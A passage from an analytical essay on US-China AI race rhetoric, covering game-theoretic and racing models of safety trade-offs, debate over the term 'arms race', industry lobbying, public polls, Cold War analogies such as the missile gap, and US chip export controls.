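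Many speeches stress both the shared danger, which lowers the reward for racing, and the rival's recklessness, which lowers trust. ABC News reported that when Amodei called for a slowdown, he also cautioned that Chinese companies might pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". Suppose such a speech persuades American officials that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, but also lowers their estimate of the chance that China will hold back from 60% to 40%. If their estimate had stayed at 60%, holding back would have been worth 1.8 and racing 1.6, so they would have held back. At 40%, holding back is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so they race, as they would have without the speech.

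Altman avoided this problem in a post the same month: "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." But if Amodei is right about the Chinese companies, a warning that left them out would mislead people, even though including them could have a bad effect.

Some warnings make falling behind seem worse. If holding back while the rival races is worth −5 instead of 0, the trust in the rival needed to justify holding back rises from 50% to about 86%. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses the term "suicide region" for this situation, in which both governments know that the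 technology is unsafe but each is more afraid that the other will get it first.

The game also treats the two countries as equals, which they are not. A freeze that kept the United States ahead might be worth 3 to Washington but only 2 to Beijing. With the other numbers unchanged, Beijing would never do better by holding back, however much it trusted the Americans. Fear alone would not slow China down, so a deal would have to offer it something else, such as access to chips.

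Real governments choose repeatedly, so each can reward the other's restraint, which should make cooperation easier than it is in the game. But that requires seeing what the other side is doing, and AI research is hard to observe.

### More racers and better information

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race among any number of teams, which could be companies or countries. Each team has a randomly drawn level of skill and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

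The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster if enmity is 1 and skill varies between 0 and 2, so that skill matters more than cutting corners but cutting corners can still decide the race:

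| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Their own skill only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

More competitors make the race more dangerous here because each has a smaller chance of winning, and so loses less by taking risks. But if teams know only their own skill and skill matters enough, adding teams can lower the risk, since a weak team that cuts corners is less likely to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI). Few of those could have competed with the leading companies, but there are certainly more than two racers.

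A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but one that knows a rival is just behind will skimp on safety. In the model, if all teams know each other's skill and the leader is half a point ahead, the leader runs a 50% risk of disaster when enmity is 1 and no risk when it is 0.5. This gives some support to Amodei's view that a lead makes caution possible. It also suggests that reducing hostility between the racers could make caution possible without a longer lead.

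So a speech claiming that China is only months behind could be dangerous even if it is accurate. This seems to conflict with the case for inspections, which would give each side more information. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Inspectors could avoid the problem by confirming that a data centre is not training a model above an agreed size, without revealing how good the country's existing models are.

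Sarah Kreps of Cornell takes nearly the opposite view of speed and uncertainty, arguing in the collection from Perry World House and RAND that developing AGI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable. If the most dangerous time is when nobody knows what a rival's AI can do, it might be better to get through it quickly. She could be right about the risk of war, but Armstrong and his colleagues were modelling accidents, which a hurried developer has less time to prevent.

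The teams in the model skip precautions even though they know exactly how dangerous that is. Telling real developers that AI is dangerous may therefore change little unless the contest between them also changes. However, finishing first is enormously valuable in the model. According to a critique of this idea in Lawfare, military AI has no finish line and rivals quickly copy one another's advances. If so, coming second is less of a disadvantage than the racers think, and they have less reason to take the risk.

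### Is "arms race" the right term?

As early as 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that both talk of a race and an actual race could encourage developers to neglect safety and increase the risk of conflict. They acknowledged that the language reflected real changes. Companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers, and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI.

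Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works at Cambridge, went further in 2025, arguing in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost only in the West. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

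Paul Scharre objects to the term "arms race" for a different reason. Political scientists usually reserve it for rivals who build up their forces unusually fast in response to each other. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre pointed out that AI made up less than 1% of American defence spending and is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. But he did think competition could lead armed forces to deploy unsafe systems. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend to agree with him about AI as a whole, but accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI.

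Spending has grown since Scharre wrote. The Pentagon's request for AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, from about 800 million to 1.8 billion dollars, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). The 2024 figure was still only about 0.2% of the department's budget request. For 2026 the Pentagon asked for 13.4 billion dollars for autonomous systems, a broader category, but this was little more than 1% of its budget. These figures probably understate the competition because they leave out civilian investment that also benefits armed forces. They still suggest that the missile race of the 1960s is a poor guide to its scale.

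### Who talks about a race, and who listens?

Companies use race language more consistently than their critics use any alternative. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, analysed 300,000 words by politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and members of the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Industry speakers repeatedly described AI as a journey on which others are trying to overtake, while campaigners and academics used many different ideas.

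*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) traces how such language spread in the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight. Industry witnesses linked light regulation to American values and to rivalry with China, and several senators then made the same connection. The companies may have influenced the senators, but many senators were already worried about China, and senators choose whom to invite.

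The race has been a common argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes it as a political tool that limits rules at home and reduces international agreements to vague principles. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Transformer found that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan and used the rivalry to support every request, including looser copyright rules for training data. Transformer's article draws on a paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent support for his view.

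Warnings that China will overtake the United States in AI are common, but officials do not always act on them. In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch", and OpenAI raised its billions from private investors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California safety bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated reason was that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of how they were used.

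The argument that the United States is in a race with China failed most clearly in 2025, when lobbyists used it to urge Congress to stop states from regulating AI. One of them, quoted by Lawfare, said that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down." The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, again citing a race with adversaries. The argument seems to have worked much better on Trump, who already agreed with it, than on the Senate.

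Polls suggest that the public wants both American leadership in AI and safe AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that public opinion broadly matches the White House's talk of a race, especially among people who know AI applications well. But when Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* asked American voters to choose in April 2026, most wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In June 2026, 54% of Republicans told Pew Research Center (2026) that being the leader in AI was important, compared with 34% of Democrats.

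*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a more careful method to survey people in seven countries. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary policies whose features varied at random, which shows how much each feature matters without asking about it directly. On average they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones, and the preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing. Public support for a treaty appears to be greater than talk of a race implies.

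Unlike these polls, an American experiment from 2019, reported in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested whether a warning changes minds. People read one of several short messages about an AI arms race with China and then gave their views. Most of the messages had little effect, but one lowered agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. A single paragraph can evidently reduce support for a build-up, though the failure of the other messages suggests that this is not easy. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and people who have now heard hundreds of warnings may react differently.

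### The missile gap and *The Day After*

The "missile gap" was a famous Cold War warning about a rival. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American officials, journalists and politicians warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead in missiles. Intelligence estimates at one stage allowed for 500 Soviet long-range missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25, fewer than America had.

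Kennedy's administration went ahead with a large build-up anyway, and eventually settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, then secretary of defence, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning. His statement is good evidence that fear of the missile gap helped cause the build-up, because he was admitting to an expensive mistake. It doesn't show that fear was the only cause. The government kept building after it knew the truth about the gap, and the Air Force had wanted many more missiles.

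The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the American fear by boasting about his missiles. When the Americans revealed how few he had, they gave him a stronger reason to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, which he did in 1962. The false alarm may therefore have contributed to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, although Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion.

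About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, in November 1983. Ronald Reagan had watched it the month before and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles.

This is a much weaker case of cause and effect. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and in his diary entry he drew two lessons from the film, that there must never be a nuclear war and that America needed a deterrent. New American missiles began arriving in West Germany within days of the broadcast. Around the same time, Reagan learned that a NATO exercise might have frightened Soviet leaders into expecting an attack, which probably gave him a better reason than the film to change his tone.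 The treaty also depended on Gorbachev, who did not take power until 1985. In *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985), Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found that the film had only limited effects on viewers' political attitudes.

Two cases cannot establish a rule, but the difference between them has a plausible explanation. A government can act alone on a warning about a rival, and the companies that build the missiles will support it, but it usually needs the rival's agreement to act on a shared danger. A mistaken warning about China's AI might also take longer to correct than the missile gap did, because AI is much harder to observe than missiles.

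### What does Trump mean by winning?

Trump talks about AI mainly as a contest. In September 2026 he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" and played down the need to slow the technology, according to ABC News. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and claimed a large lead over China, according to Stan (2026), *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*, which draws on press accounts. He promised to encourage the technology and rejected global control of it.

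In terms of the game, Trump makes winning sound more valuable, and he doesn't mention what the winner might lose by winning too quickly. If leaders in Beijing believe that whoever wins AI wins everything, they have less reason to hold back, even if they trust him completely.

Trump's new name for AI makes this worse. He told the UN that American documents would call AI "super intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. A week later he signed an executive order to make the change, which the White House described in *Fact Sheet* (2026). The reason he gave is about prestige and contains no warning. But a Chinese analyst who read "whoever wins super intelligence wins" in the term's ordinary, narrow sense would take it as an announcement that the United States is racing to build AI far beyond human ability, when Trump may have meant only that he wants American companies to sell the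 best chatbots.

Trump has also announced a Super Intelligence Force. Its budget and orders would be better evidence of what the administration fears than its urgent-sounding name.

The desire for national prestige can drive a race between countries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* mentions Joslyn Barnhart's study of the space race, which suggests that this desire may also influence the US-China rivalry in AI. The United States spent enormous sums to land people on the Moon before the Soviet Union, although being first brought little direct military benefit. A president who wants to be seen winning might likewise hurry AI development without believing that national survival depends on it.

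### Export controls and the race

The American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are the most important policy that writers attribute to the story of an AI race. When the Biden administration introduced them in October 2022, the Commerce Department said that China was using such chips to develop nuclear and other weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had called for "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies.

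Most of these reasons concern ordinary military and technological rivalry. The nuclear danger among them is that China will build better weapons, not that a machine will start a war. Transformer argues that fear of AGI also played a part. Several people who helped create the controls had worked on AI and national security at the same research centre, and one, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. This makes the influence plausible, but an official can know about a risk without basing a decision on it. The controls also came a month before ChatGPT, when few politicians were thinking about AGI.

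By the end of Biden's term, the fear was more explicit. Axios reporters, quoted in Transformer, wrote that all of the administration's moves were meant to stop China from getting to advanced AI first. By then the administration had also limited chip sales to many other countries. Talk of AGI probably made the controls broader and longer-lasting, even if it did not start them.

Trump kept the language of a race but changed the policy. His adviser David Sacks said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", which is an argument for selling chips. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed. In December 2025 Trump decided to allow sales of its H200 chip to China. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the wider change partly to American technology companies that wanted foreign customers, and thinks the chance that the controls encouraged innovation in China is no smaller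 than the chance that they held it back.

These are the reasons that officials gave for several American decisions, and what else probably explains them:

| Decision | Main reason officials gave | What else probably mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2022 | Chinese weapons, military decisions and human rights abuses | Keeping a general technological lead; some fear of AGI |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | A race for "global dominance" | Companies' wish for less regulation |
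| H200 sales, 2025 | Making other countries rely on American technology | Nvidia's sales; better trade relations |
| Military AI strategy, 2026 | A race with adversaries | Ordinary military rivalry |
| Renaming AI, 2026 | "Artificial" sounds fake | Prestige |

Warnings about the rival accompanied these large policy decisions, none of which rested mainly on a fear of losing control of AI. Officials cite that shared danger for smaller measures, such as the planned US-China channel for AI incidents, and companies cite it for short voluntary delays. This does not prove that warnings about a rival are more persuasive than warnings about a shared danger, since the large policies also have rich supporters and don't need Beijing's agreement.

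American rhetoric and controls can also affect China's choices. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which tougher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when Trump published the Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it is direct evidence that American talk of a race can weaken the people in Beijing who might favour restraint.

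### The case that the race is real

The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that governments respond mainly to what their rivals can do. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its armed forces are trying to buy the technology. The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and China's latest five-year plan promises to explore paths towards it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites the Bank of China's plan to invest 1 trillion yuan and reports that Beijing has told AI leaders not to travel to the United States. An American official who knew all this would want to stay ahead even without having heard a speech by Amodei or Trump.

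A security dilemma can exist without rhetoric, because two armed forces that fear each other's software are competing whatever anyone calls it. Avoiding the word "race" might even do harm if it left the public unaware of a danger that officials were managing in secret. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition and its risks are real but questions important parts of Washington's account of it.

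This case is convincing for commercial and military AI, but much less so for a Chinese state race to superintelligence. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on using AI throughout the economy and does not mention AGI. Beijing also has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state effort. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion when Transformer compared it with OpenAI, which had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone.

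A shortage of advanced chips may be forcing that restraint. A government without enough chips would sensibly concentrate on making good use of the AI it has, and might behave very differently if it could buy or make enough of them. The evidence is also going out of date quickly. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. By November 2026 the Party's main theory journal was warning about an intelligence explosion, and Chinese companies were openly trying to build AI that improves itself.

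American talk of a race with China has also changed less than the policies it is used to justify. Under Biden, winning meant denying China chips, but under Trump it has come to include selling them. It would be odd for the same Chinese behaviour to justify opposite policies if the rhetoric simply reflected that behaviour. Officials and companies often seem to choose a policy for other reasons and then describe it as a way to win.

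Even an exaggerated story about a race could come true. If Beijing did gather its chips into one national project, many Americans would say they had been right all along, while Chinese officials would say they were responding to Washington. Records showing whether planning began after a technical breakthrough or after an American declaration would help settle the matter, but they would probably stay secret for a long time. Historians waited about 30 years for the Soviet documents that explained why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba.
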